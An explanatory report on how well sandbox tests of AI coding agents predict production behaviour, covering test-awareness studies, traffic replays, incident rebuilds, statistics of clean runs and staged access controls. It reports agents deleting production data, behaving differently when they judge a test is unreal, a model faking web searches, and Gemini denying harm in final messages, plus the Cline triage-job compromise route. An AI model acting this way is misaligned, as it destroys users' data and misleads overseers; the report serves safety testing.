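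The models were much better at telling tests from ordinary use when the task itself was unusual. In the institute's main tests, the model worked as a research assistant at an AI company and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. Models could tell these sessions from ordinary use and often cited the high stakes as the reason. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish clues in the environment, which better simulation can remove, from clues in the task. They argue that clues in the task are less of a problem if the same tasks also occur in real use, because the model would be equally likely to suspect a test there.

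When it could reason first, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned unprompted that the situation might be a test in 17.1% of cases, compared with 36.3% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models that mentioned this often went on to treat the situation as real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the institute couldn't read its reasoning.

Such rates are easier to interpret next to a baseline from real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that a model called Beam mentioned being tested about as often in most of its developer's safety tests as on deployment prompts. The exception was tests in which a user tries to talk the model out of its rules.

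### Which way behaviour changes

An agent may behave better when it thinks somebody is watching. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models they tested, but they warn that their tests could miss a model that sabotages research only when it is highly confident that nobody will catch it.

There is also evidence of change in the other direction. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), an agent that judged its task to be artificial became more willing to act outside its scope, although the paper does not present this as the main explanation for its results. Anthropic's reruns of one of its 2026 incidents are clearer evidence, because the model's decision to back off depended on whether it believed the environment was real.

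If coding agents generally react like this, a recognisable sandbox makes them seem more destructive than they would be in production. But the evidence comes from a few models on unusual tasks, and nobody has shown which way an agent's behaviour shifts during routine database work. A team therefore has to make the test look more like the real work, because it can't know whether an agent that recognises the test will behave better or worse in production.

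### Tests built from real traffic

Williams and colleagues tried to forecast a new model's misbehaviour before its release by reusing real conversations with an earlier model. They removed identifying details and cut each conversation off after a message from the user. The new model then wrote the next reply, and an automatic grader checked it for misbehaviour. After the release, they graded the new model's real conversations in the same way to check the forecast. They also looked for signs that the model recognised it was being tested, and all three rates in such replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

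When the real rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. In the categories that allowed a comparison with OpenAI's older collection of difficult prompts, the method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the older prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, its estimates were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same.

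Replaying real requests can give misleading results if the replay system differs from production. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for how often the model used the browser tool as a calculator while pretending to have searched the web. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The error came mainly from differences between the replay environment and production, not from the choice of conversations. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a different procedure for generating replies. With a perfect environment, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

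Coding sessions are harder to replay because the agent reads and changes things outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased model work on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. To replay about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used Codex, the researchers had another model imitate the tools. That model could consult the original session and a database of past tool calls, run commands in a container with the code as it was at the time, and look things up through read-only connections to network services.

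A judge model was shown a real and a simulated continuation and asked to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time, close to chance, when it had all of them. A convincing tool result can still be wrong, as with any imitated service. Replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 produced rates of misbehaviour similar to the real ones, which is more reassuring.

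The shop's owner could do something similar on a small scale by saving past requests to the agent, along with the matching version of the code and a masked copy of the database from that time. A new model can then work through last month's jobs before it gets any new ones.

Such tests will miss most rare failures. If something goes wrong once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has about a 10% chance of containing a case. Old traffic also lacks the requests that people won't make until a new model can handle them.

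### What a clean result covers

A clean result is evidence only about the conditions that the test reproduced. For the shop's migration, an honest report might read: "On a masked copy of Monday's data, with production's database version and no other traffic, the migration finished in 40 seconds and the checkout tests passed." If the masking preserved the duplicates, this is good evidence that Monday's rows don't break the new rule. Because the test had no other traffic, it doesn't show what happens when customers place orders during the migration.

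A report on the agent also needs to specify the model, instructions and tasks, because fifty runs in which the agent left a stray password alone are evidence about that particular setup. If every run began with a request that looked like an exam question, the results are much weaker evidence of how the agent will behave when it gets stuck in staging during ordinary work.

Writing down the conditions also shows the owner what to test next. Here, the owner could rerun the migration while a script places orders at Friday evening's rate.

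## Measuring whether a test environment is faithful enough

Whether the web shop's masked copy is faithful enough depends on which failure the owner is worried about, such as one caused by duplicate email addresses or by heavy traffic on a Friday evening. A team has to identify that failure before it measures anything.

*Enterprise Software Service Emulation* (2016), which describes how to imitate large networks of company services, also considers an imitation accurate enough if the team can run the test scenarios it wants. For example, a mock payment provider that accepts every card is good enough for testing the confirmation page, but it can't be used to test how the shop handles a declined card.

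### Grading the evidence for one claim

Singh and colleagues have built a measurement framework on this idea. A reviewer starts from a claim about production and grades the evidence for it on up to fifteen dimensions. Nine of them translate fairly easily to a coding agent's environment:

| Dimension | What it could mean for the web shop |
|---|---|
| World fidelity | Tables, files and error messages look like production's |
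| Timing | Locks, delays and timeouts last about as long |
| Network | Connections behave and fail as they do in production |
| Controllability | The owner can vary the data, the load and the task |
| Fault injection | The owner can make a service fail on purpose |
| Observability | The logs record whatever the claim is about |
| Containment | The agent's actions have no effects outside |
| Reproducibility | A rerun with the same settings gives the same result |
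| Transfer evidence | Somebody has compared earlier results with what happened in production |

The other six are the portability of test scenarios, the realism of motors and machinery, the use of production hardware and software, scale, openness to audit, and governance records.

Each dimension gets a grade of strong, moderate, weak or absent, and missing information counts as absent. The claim D then gets the lowest grade among the dimensions it depends on, L(D) = min e(d), where e(d) is the grade on dimension d.

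Suppose the owner wants to claim that the migration is safe to run on Friday evening. The masked copy kept its duplicates, the logs are complete, and every rerun gives the same result, so those grades are strong. Earlier migrations behaved in production much as they had in the sandbox, so the transfer evidence is moderate. But nobody placed orders during the test, so the timing grade is weak, which makes the whole claim weak. Fifty more runs without traffic wouldn't strengthen the claim. The owner can add traffic to the test, or claim only that Monday's rows satisfy the new rule.

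Singh and colleagues apply the rule to an agent that scores well on WebArena and ToolSandbox, two test suites with self-hosted websites and simulated tools. Even if the test records are excellent, there is no evidence that the agent is safe on real accounts unless someone has shown that permission checks would contain it there. The test supports only the claim that the agent can complete tasks with the access the sandbox gave it.

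The grades are judgments, and a reviewer could improve a result by leaving out a dimension that would lower it. Singh and colleagues forbid this, but the formula doesn't prevent it. They also stress that a grade isn't a probability of safety. The framework is most useful for identifying missing measurements.

### Likeness and prediction

The grades for world fidelity, timing and network show how closely parts of the sandbox resemble their counterparts in production. Transfer evidence shows whether results in the sandbox have predicted results outside it, and good grades on the parts aren't enough to establish this. Singh and colleagues graded families of sandboxes, such as driving simulators, against claims about real deployment, and no family got a strong grade for transfer.

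*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) sets out levels of validation for world models, AI systems that generate a simulated world in which to test robots and cars. At the lowest level, the simulated world only has to look plausible. At higher levels, it has to respond to the tested system's actions, and its developers have to state the conditions under which it is valid. The highest level requires measurements showing that success in the simulation correlates with success in reality.

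When Oefinger and colleagues tested two driving models on the lower rungs, the one that generated better video was worse at following the driver's actions. Two models are a very small sample, but EnvSimBench found a similar gap in simulated services, which often gave correct replies when their records were wrong.

### Comparing settings and recorded traffic

The cheapest way to check an environment is to compare its configuration with production's. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, sort the possible differences into four groups, which make a reasonable checklist:

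- Observation: does the agent see the same things?
- Action: can it do the same things?
- Transition: do its actions have the same effects?
- Reward: does success mean the same thing?

A script can compare the test environment's versions, settings, permissions and triggers with production's every night. It will find, for example, that production runs a newer version of PostgreSQL, but it will miss differences in anything nobody thought to include in the comparison, and it doesn't show which differences matter.

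*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of which differences from production distort test results. It tested 21 models on 199 tool-use tasks, altered in 22 ways that were each based on a real bug report or a published study. Typos and rewordings lowered accuracy by less than 5%, runtime errors by about 30%, and misleading information about the tools by about 40%. If this holds more widely, a sandbox whose services never time out distorts results much more than one with slightly different wording. But most of the models were small, and the strongest current models may cope better. The tasks were also short, and the runtime errors always occurred on the first call.

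Recorded traffic can reveal differences that nobody listed. ClawsBench compared its mocks' replies with those from real accounts. The shop could test its own software in the same way, by sending a day's recorded requests to the sandbox and comparing the replies with the ones customers got. It should also compare the rows that each request changed, since a request can get the same reply but change the data differently. The comparison covers only requests that somebody has already made.

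### Planting known faults

Deliberately adding faults to an environment is a more direct way to find out whether it reveals failures. The shop's owner could add a mock payment provider that charges the card and then times out, an expired key, or a migration that removes an index from a large table. If the usual tests detect 14 of 20 such faults, the estimated detection rate is 70%. The owner knows which faults are present and can add as many as needed.

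When programmers do this with code, they call it mutation testing. A tool makes small changes to a program, such as turning a plus into a minus, and counts how many of these mutants the tests catch. The method relies on what *Mutation Analysis* (2022) calls the coupling effect, which is that tests that catch simple faults are very likely to catch complex ones too.

Evidence is mixed on how well mutants substitute for real faults. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) cites earlier work in which carefully selected mutants gave a good indication of how well tests detect real faults. It also cites a study of four ways to order tests, which concluded that mutants may not be an effective substitute for real faults. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) warns that standard mutants may contain too many simple arithmetic and logic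 errors and too few faults in algorithms and data structures.

This bias matters even more when the aim is to measure an environment. A minus sign typed instead of a plus gives the wrong total in both an empty sandbox and production, so catching it provides evidence about the tests but almost none about the sandbox. The planted faults have to depend on something the sandbox might lack, such as production's load, timing, settings or old records. A team that plants only coding errors could detect all of them in an environment that would miss every fault that depends on production conditions.

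Real failures avoid this problem, but they are hard to recreate. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) cites an attempt that reproduced only 52% of the real faults in curated collections.

### Replaying past incidents

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes ROGUE-AI, a system that rebuilds reported AI agent incidents offline and has current models face the decision that led to each one. The system produced 108 rebuilds of 96 incidents from 253 reports.

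In the rebuild of the SaaStr deletion, a user reports a broken search during a code freeze. The project's tests use the production database and recreate the table of executives on every run, so an agent that runs the tests to check its fix wipes 1,206 records. The matched control is identical except that its tests use a temporary database. The models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the production database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

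Lemkin instead described the agent running destructive commands after some queries came back empty. The rebuild is therefore good evidence that a shared database is dangerous, but weaker evidence about what happened in July 2025. The control is still valuable because it helps rule out the possibility that the task alone was enough to cause the deletion.

ROGUE-AI also runs a deliberately reckless script to check that the harm is possible. The script must cause the harm in the incident version and must not cause it in the control. Any team could copy this check. If a script that runs every dangerous command can't damage anything in the sandbox, an agent's clean run there is no evidence that the agent was careful.

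Wang and colleagues report that they reproduced the harm in 89% of the 108 rebuilds, but this includes results from older models and later repairs. In the main runs, at least one of five current models caused the harm in 57 rebuilds (53%). Older or weaker models then caused it in another 23 without changes. Another 16 reproduced the harm in later rounds, for example after the researchers restored a product detail or gave the agent more turns.

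The remaining 12 failed mostly because the public reports left out what came before the harmful step. Seven of these involved destructive actions or cloud operations, for which reports typically give the command but little of the conversation and tool output that led to it. A team replaying its own incidents can avoid this by saving the whole session, along with the model version, the instructions and the state of the data.

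Whether an incident repeats also depends on who rebuilds its environment. When a different model rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the first versions, only 6 gave the same result as before. ROGUE-AI also builds a new environment for each incident, so it doesn't measure the fidelity of an existing sandbox. To measure that, a team has to put the old code, data and task into the sandbox and see whether the failure appears there.

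The choice of incidents to replay also matters. In Wang and colleagues' catalogue, 62 of the 72 incidents with real harm involved no attacker, while 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on products were prompt injections, in which planted text gives the agent instructions. A team worried about an agent wiping the wrong database would learn little from replaying those demonstrations. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a public catalogue, helps with this choice because it separates actual harm from attacks that were only demonstrated.

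Some reports are also wrong. Wang and colleagues corrected 76 of their 253 records and found two that conflicted with their sources. One concerned an agent that supposedly deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, apparently the case Tom's Hardware covered. The broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

### Comparing verdicts with what happened later

The best evidence that a sandbox predicts production is a record of how its predictions turned out. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports such a record for smart homes. Its main measure is the false clearance risk, the share of cases that pass in the test environment and then fail in the real one.

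In a typical trial, a command switched a light on or off, and a check followed after a fixed delay, sometimes only a twentieth of a second. The same trial ran in a simulator and on a real light recorded by a camera. Before each session, the researchers checked that the camera could detect whether the light was on or off. If the room was too bright or too dark for that, they recorded the evidence as missing rather than as agreement.

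The simulator cleared all 240 trials with single lights. How many of these clearances were false depends on what counts as success:

| What counts as success | False clearances, measured lights | False clearances, new path |
|---|---|---|
| The command counts as complete | 240 of 240 | Not measured |
| The software reports the right state | 20 of 240 | 53 of 132 |
| The camera sees the right state | 42 of 240 | 38 of 132 |
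| The state is right after settling | 0 of 240 | 0 of 132 |

All 42 failures on camera came from switching a light off and checking it within a quarter of a second. A slightly later check would have shown every light in the right state.

In the new path, a door sensor switches a lamp. Zhan and colleagues calculated a risk profile from other trials, with a separate failure rate for each kind of check, direction and path. They locked the profile before testing the door sensor, which they had never measured with physical devices. The verdicts on this path came from the home's real control software running with virtual devices, which is a closer imitation than the simulator.

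In all 11 sessions, the profile predicted failures better than a simpler one that ignored the type of check and the direction. In the eight sessions of the second round, its average squared error was 0.088, compared with 0.200 for the simpler profile and 0.317 for trusting every pass. But a lookup table of how long each device usually took had an error of 0.034 and was the most accurate in seven of the eight sessions. The researchers had kept the lighting steady in that round, and a record of what each device did last time is hard to improve on when conditions are stable.

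A second simulator didn't help. It agreed with the first in every case that both could judge, including the ones where both were wrong.

### What carries over to coding agents

The failure rates don't generalize to other environments. They come from one home, and at two other sites the same procedure found no false clearances in the checks it could make, partly because the software there waited for a device to confirm a change before reporting it. Lights are also unusually easy to test because leaving one on slightly too long does no harm, whereas a team can't repeatedly delete its production database to check how well the sandbox predicted the result.

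Timing also matters in test environments for coding agents, because cloud services often accept a request before carrying it out, and a copy of a database can lag behind the original. An agent that deletes a server, checks right away and still finds it may conclude that the deletion failed and try something more drastic. A sandbox where every change takes effect immediately would never reveal this problem.

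The shop's owner can keep the same kind of records, saving the result of every sandbox check for each change and writing down what happened in production over, say, the next two weeks. The owner should fix the checks and the period in advance, because it is easy to decide afterwards that a failure was outside the test's scope. The production outcomes also have to come from monitoring that would have detected a failure, not from the agent's own account. In ROGUE-AI, Gemini 3.5 Flash left out or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

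Such a record can show how many of the sandbox's passes were wrong but not how many of its rejections were, because rejected changes never reach production. To estimate the number of wrong rejections, the owner can take old changes that are known to have worked in production, run them in the sandbox, and count how many it rejects.

Old changes also help separate errors caused by the test environment from those caused by differences in the model or the requests. Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment and compared the results with the real ones. Because the model and the kind of request were the same, any difference must have come mainly from the replay environment. The web shop can run the same check on last month's changes before its next release.

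A prediction should also beat a simple guess. Across 60 comparisons, Williams and colleagues' forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates, but for GPT-5.4 they did no better overall than assuming no change. Some kinds of misbehaviour are much more common than others, so a forecast can rank them correctly and still miss what a new release changes.

Ordinary test scores may predict production results even less well. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) compares offline test scores with results from live experiments on users. None of the 18 selected pairings of a test score with a live result showed a statistically significant association when the researchers analysed the project's two phases separately. The samples were small, so the researchers could have missed a real association, but a team can't assume that a better score means a better result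 in production.

### From a detection rate to a decision

Suppose the shop has had 20 incidents, and the owner replays them all in the sandbox. Twelve reappear and the tests detect them, so the estimated detection rate is 60%. With only 20 incidents, the 95% interval runs from about 39% to 78%.

Suppose also that 10% of the agent's changes contain a harmful fault, and that the sandbox wrongly rejects 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 changes, 100 are harmful, and 40 of these pass. Of the 900 harmless changes, 855 pass. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a change is harmful although it passed:

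(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.045

A pass therefore lowers the risk from 10% to about 4.5%. With a detection rate of 95%, only 5 harmful changes would pass, and the risk would fall to about 0.6%. The detection rate is also uncertain. If it is 39%, the remaining risk is 6.7%, and if it is 78%, the remaining risk is 2.5%.

The starting risk matters just as much. If the agent is editing an old part of the code where 30% of changes go wrong, and the tests catch 60% of those, a change that passes still has about a 15% chance of going wrong. The owner can estimate the starting risk from past releases, preferably those with similar changes.

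A high detection rate means little if the sandbox also rejects most harmless changes. Kaur (2026) makes this point in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, about tests that try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model. If a method finds a problem in 90% of attempts on an unsafe model and 10% on a safe one, a single clean result cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to a ninth of what they were, but if the rate is 90% for both, a clean result leaves the odds unchanged.

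The 60% could be too low or too high. If the sandbox already existed when the incidents happened, they include only the faults it missed, because the faults it caught never became incidents. Its rate for all faults would then be higher. But if the owner improved the sandbox after each incident to catch that fault, the 60% is too high. It is safer to improve the sandbox using older incidents and measure it on newer ones.

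### What 300 clean runs allow

The same owner may want to know how often the agent does something destructive. Suppose it completes 300 staging tasks without doing so. If the true rate per run is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, or 1% for 300 runs. Statisticians call this the rule of three, which Kaur traces to Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983.

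For 300 clean runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but the result can't rule out 100 failures in 10,000 live runs. With fewer runs the limit is higher, and the exact formula in *Physical AI* (2026) puts it at 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50. Wang and colleagues ran the SaaStr rebuild three times each in Codex and Claude Code, and neither product wiped the data, but three clean runs are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 63%.

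Clean runs provide very little evidence about rare failures. Showing that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. Kaur gives the example of using 520 prompts to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. A clean result is 77% as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so it is only weak evidence for the lower rate.

All of these figures assume independent runs, and repeated runs of similar tasks aren't independent. If a task gives the agent no reason to delete anything, the agent will pass it the tenth time for the same reason as the first. In ROGUE-AI, differences between the rebuilds explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between models explained only 2%. In SimVerity, six of the eight sessions in the second round produced identical results in all 12 trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied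 and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) objects to treating repeated attempts at one task as independent trials, and notes that a reported rate of 0% can't be interpreted without the number of attempts.

Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. Suppose the 300 runs are 30 tasks with ten runs each. With a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to about 55 independent runs, and the limit rises from 1% to 5.5%. If all ten runs of a task always have the same outcome, they count as only 30 independent runs, and the limit is 10%. When no run has failed, the correlation can't be estimated because the outcomes don't vary. It is therefore more cautious to use the number of tasks as the sample size, and to use the next 270 runs for new tasks.

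Running the same tasks in two environments helps compare them. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage computer networks, replays the same faults with different tools and examines the cases where only one version led to damage. The shop's owner could run the same 50 tasks in the old sandbox and in a more realistic one. Any task that goes wrong in only one of them points to a difference worth investigating.

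The limit also applies only to the sandbox. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that such guarantees rely on assumptions that audits don't test about how results carry over. If the sandbox reveals 60% of the failures that production would show, a limit of 1% in the sandbox becomes about 1.7% in production, or up to 167 failures in 10,000 runs. If the sandbox can't produce the failure, no number of clean runs can establish a limit for production.

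## The route from test environment to production

If the web shop's sandbox reveals 60% of the harmful faults in an agent's changes, the other 40% will show up only in production. The owner can limit the damage from those faults by widening the agent's access in steps, taking each step only after the previous one has gone well.

| Step | What it newly reveals | What it can still harm | What should send the agent back |
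|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Real data, load and settings | Privacy, speed, and anyone who follows the agent's bad advice | A leak, or queries that slow the site |
| Shadow runs, whose outputs the team discards | What the agent would do with today's requests | The same, plus anything that the block on writes misses | An attempted action that the owner would have forbidden |
| Proposed changes that a pipeline applies | How the agent's changes work after release | Everything the pipeline can change | Releases that the team has to reverse |
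| Canary release | How a change copes with real customers | The customers in the canary, and whatever they share with the rest | Errors or delays above a preset limit |
| Direct action | How the agent reacts to the results of its own actions | Everything its permissions cover | A failed fix that it keeps repeating |

The pipeline does the releasing in a canary, so the agent needs no more access for it than for a proposal.

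### Reading production

With read-only access, the agent could have found the shop's duplicate emails before it wrote the migration. An agent with read-only access can't delete anything, but whatever it reads still goes to the model's host.

The agent can also overload the database. Suppose it looks for customers with similar names by comparing every account with every other one. That takes 190 comparisons for the twenty made-up customers in the test environment, but about eight trillion for the four million in production, where the checkout may become very slow while the comparisons run.

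*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) calls for redaction and rate limits even for read-only assistants. PostgreSQL can stop queries that exceed a time limit, but a login can normally change its own limit. Giving the agent a replica is safer because a slow query there mostly slows the replica rather than the production database.

### Shadow runs

In a shadow run, the agent works on real requests while the system blocks its writes and messages. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends this for measuring how often unfamiliar cases come up and for finding privacy leaks before they do harm. According to *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), shadow runs also reveal missing data, fragile connections between systems, and corrections that employees have been making unnoticed. For example, if someone at the shop fixes misspelled postcodes by hand every morning, the shadow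 run will reveal this on its first day of new orders.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor that checks an agent's output for signs of fabricated text. In offline tests, it caught all six faults and raised no false alarms on four harmless cases. On its first production run, it raised a false alarm over a star-rating field that about ten sources shared and that repeated legitimately, and the alarm would have recurred every day. Because the monitor was in shadow mode, the mistake had no consequences, and its developers fixed the rule the same day. The monitor then raised no alarms in a 26-day trial. This is decent evidence that false alarms are now rare, but it doesn't show that the monitor would catch a real fabrication in production.

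Shadow runs become less realistic as tasks get longer. If the agent merges two accounts and the system blocks the write, the agent still sees two accounts when it looks again. The team can send the writes to a database branch instead, but then everything outside the database needs a stand-in.

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that help run online services and grades the evidence for each. A shadow run counts as evidence that people use a system, but not that it improves anything. The survey gives its highest grade only to a canary or another controlled comparison in production that measures recovery and side effects.

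### Proposals and canary releases

At the next step, the agent submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before it joins the main code. If a reviewer accepts the change, the pipeline tests and releases it. A bad change can now reach every customer if both the reviewer and the tests miss it.

A canary release sends a new version to a small share of customers first, so a fault reaches fewer of them. For example, an online shop that gets 200 orders an hour might send 5% of them, or ten an hour, through a new checkout. If the new checkout breaks one order in five, the chance of at least one failure in the first hour is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If it takes 15 minutes to stop a release after the first failure, a full release breaks about ten more orders, while the canary breaks 0.5 on average.

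The canary is much worse at finding rare faults. If the new version breaks one order in a thousand, the chance of a failure in the first hour is about 1%. The owner would have to run the canary for 300 hours to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

A canary also can't contain a change to something all customers share. The shop has one customer table, so the rule that emails must be unique takes effect for everybody at once, including the 95% still using the old checkout.

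*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) requires every canary to have an explicit stop condition and an explicit authority to stop it. OpenAI's delay in stopping a training run in September 2026 showed that these requirements are easy to neglect.

### Moving up and back down

Several proposals make it harder for an agent to gain access than to lose it. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent moves up only with a record of competence at a skill and a person's recorded authorisation, but it moves down automatically when quality drops. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), which covers agents that run computer networks, tracks how often the system has to roll back an agent's changes and how often people override the agent. If failures rise sharply across the system, all agents are limited to giving advice. This makes sense because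 an unnecessary demotion usually only delays work.

The evidence for a promotion is often thin. In *Progressive Crystallization* (2026), an agent can read freely but needs approval to write. As evidence builds up, ordinary code takes over more of each task, and the model is removed entirely only after at least 50 successful runs. Fifty successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%. That may be good enough here, because a person also reviews the code that replaces the model, but it would be weak evidence for letting an agent delete servers on its own.

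Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority for one class of action at a time, based only on its record in that class. A hundred successful restarts don't show that an agent can be trusted with a migration. An agent's record also applies only to the setup in which it was earned. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* treats each version that emerges during a canary as a new candidate, unless a separate procedure justifies the changes. By the same logic, a new model should start again from a lower step.

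There is little experience with agents at the highest level of access. Of the 22 systems that Zhao and colleagues audited, 14 only advised people, six could investigate but not change anything, and two could write to the systems they managed. Neither of those two had evidence from a controlled comparison in production. The audit excludes general coding agents, which developers often run with far more access, so it is better evidence of how little researchers have tested than of how cautious users are.

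### The pipeline as a shared resource

The proposal step works only if an agent without a production login can't change production without approval. The release job may give the agent a way to do so, because the job has that login and runs what other people and programs have written. An agent that can edit a test script, a build setting or a cached file may be able to control what the job does.

This happened in the automation of Cline, an open-source coding agent. Rizwan (2026) explains in *Post-mortem* that in December 2025 the project added a job in which Claude sorted incoming user reports. Any GitHub user could file a report, and Claude could run shell commands while reading it. The job's permissions looked harmless because it could write to the reports but only read the code. However, it shared a cache with the nightly release job, which held the credentials for publishing Cline.

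The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026. The maintainers didn't act on the report until Khan published it on 9 February, and then removed the job within 30 minutes. They also tried to replace the exposed credentials, but deleted the wrong token for the npm package registry. The registry's management page showed no active tokens, so they thought they had finished. On 17 February somebody used the surviving token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. This version also installed OpenClaw, another open-source program, which is legitimate but which users hadn't requested. It remained the current release for about eight hours.

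The maintainers compared the release with the previous one file by file and found no malicious code, so the harm was small. Someone with the same access could have sent malicious code to everyone who installed the update.

The triage job had a route to production that its list of permissions did not show. Cline's release jobs no longer use the cache, and publishing no longer depends on a long-lived token. Each new version carries a signed record of the code and the job that produced it. A team with a similar pipeline should list everything its release job reads and keep agents from writing to any of it without review.

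That review must also be able to stop the release. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection without preventing the change from running, from an effective gate, where a rejection blocks the change. A team can test this by rejecting a harmless change and checking whether it is released anyway.

### Refusing deletions in Kubernetes

Kubernetes is a system that runs containers across many machines. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, proposes a design for agents that manage it. The design assumes that an attacker already controls the agent, so every limit has to hold whatever the model does. It sorts actions by risk and environment:

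| Action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change or simulate it | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person merges it |
| Change something | Automatic | Automatic, with a notice | After approval |
| Delete something | After approval | After approval | Refused |

A gateway checks each tool call and its arguments. Kubernetes then checks the request with an admission rule, which its central server applies before accepting a change. An example rule blocks an agent's request to delete a workload and returns a message directing the agent to open a pull request instead. It also blocks requests to reduce a workload to zero copies, which would also take it offline. The rule would still apply to an agent that got past the gateway with a stolen token.

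The example rule needs to be adapted before anyone relies on it. It covers two kinds of workload but not, for example, the disk behind a database, which needs separate permissions to protect it. The rule also applies only to requests made under the agents' own identities. In Podala Narasimha's full design, tool servers send the requests under their own identities, so the rule has to cover those too.

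Even a complete rule against deletions by agents can't stop a bad deletion that a reviewer approves. Once somebody merges the pull request, a deployment tool performs the deletion under its own identity, so the rule for agents no longer applies.

Rules can also permit unwise actions. In one of Podala Narasimha's scenarios, an agent keeps restarting a service that is failing because of a database problem, and each restart makes things worse. A circuit breaker stops the restarts after a set number of failed attempts and hands the problem to a person. Tallam (2026) adds in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that most policy systems judge each request separately. They may allow an agent to read a confidential file and later send a message outside, although the two actions together amount to a leak.

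Podala Narasimha's design is untested. The paper reports no measurements of how many attacks the controls stop or how much they slow the agent down.

### Staged changes and delayed deletion at Railway

Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, collects changes to a project and shows them as a list of differences. According to Abdelwahab, the changes don't take effect until somebody deploys them. This safeguard helps only if the agent doesn't deploy the changes itself.

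Railway also delays the deletion of a volume by 48 hours, as Abdelwahab describes in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*. The server checks that the user is an administrator and, if the account has two-factor authentication, asks for the second factor. It then marks the volume for deletion and emails the administrators. If one of them cancels within the 48 hours, the server restores the volume. Otherwise, it permanently deletes the data.

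The code in that article skipped the delay if the request didn't ask for it or came without a user or a record of the staged change. A safeguard like this has to cover every way of deleting data, as the PocketOS incident showed. Railway has since extended the delay to all deletions through its API.

A 48-hour delay before a volume is permanently deleted protects data that somebody notices is gone within that time. It doesn't help with a volume that nobody checks until the end of the month, and an email sent on Friday evening may go unread for most of the 48 hours. The delay also doesn't cover the rows inside the volume, so a `DELETE` statement in the database takes effect immediately. Cancelling the deletion involves restoring the volume, so the app has probably been without its database in the meantime.

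Staged review has limits as well. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, Railway customer johanstivenrengifo reported asking the platform's own agent about a connection error. The agent allegedly replaced the database with a new one and deleted the disk that held the data. Abdelwahab says this agent stages all destructive operations for review. The report is unverified, and the customer didn't say whether they had approved anything. But a user could easily approve a "fix" for a connection error without noticing that the list of changes includes deleting a disk.

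### Amazon's Kiro interruption and the rules that followed

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that engineers at Amazon Web Services had let Kiro, the company's coding agent, make changes in mid-December. According to Reuters' summary in The Standard, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a customer-facing system was interrupted for 13 hours. The newspaper's article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, adds that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the people using them. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which was normally required.

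Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that any tool or manual action could have led to the same result. It described the event as extremely limited, affecting one cost-reporting service in one of its 39 regions, and denied that a second event had affected AWS. It introduced safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access.

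The two accounts conflict less than they sound. The access settings allowed Kiro to delete the environment, and Kiro decided to do it. Amazon is right that the settings were easier to fix than Kiro's decision-making. But a person with the same permissions might not have deleted the environment, so it matters that an agent was using them.

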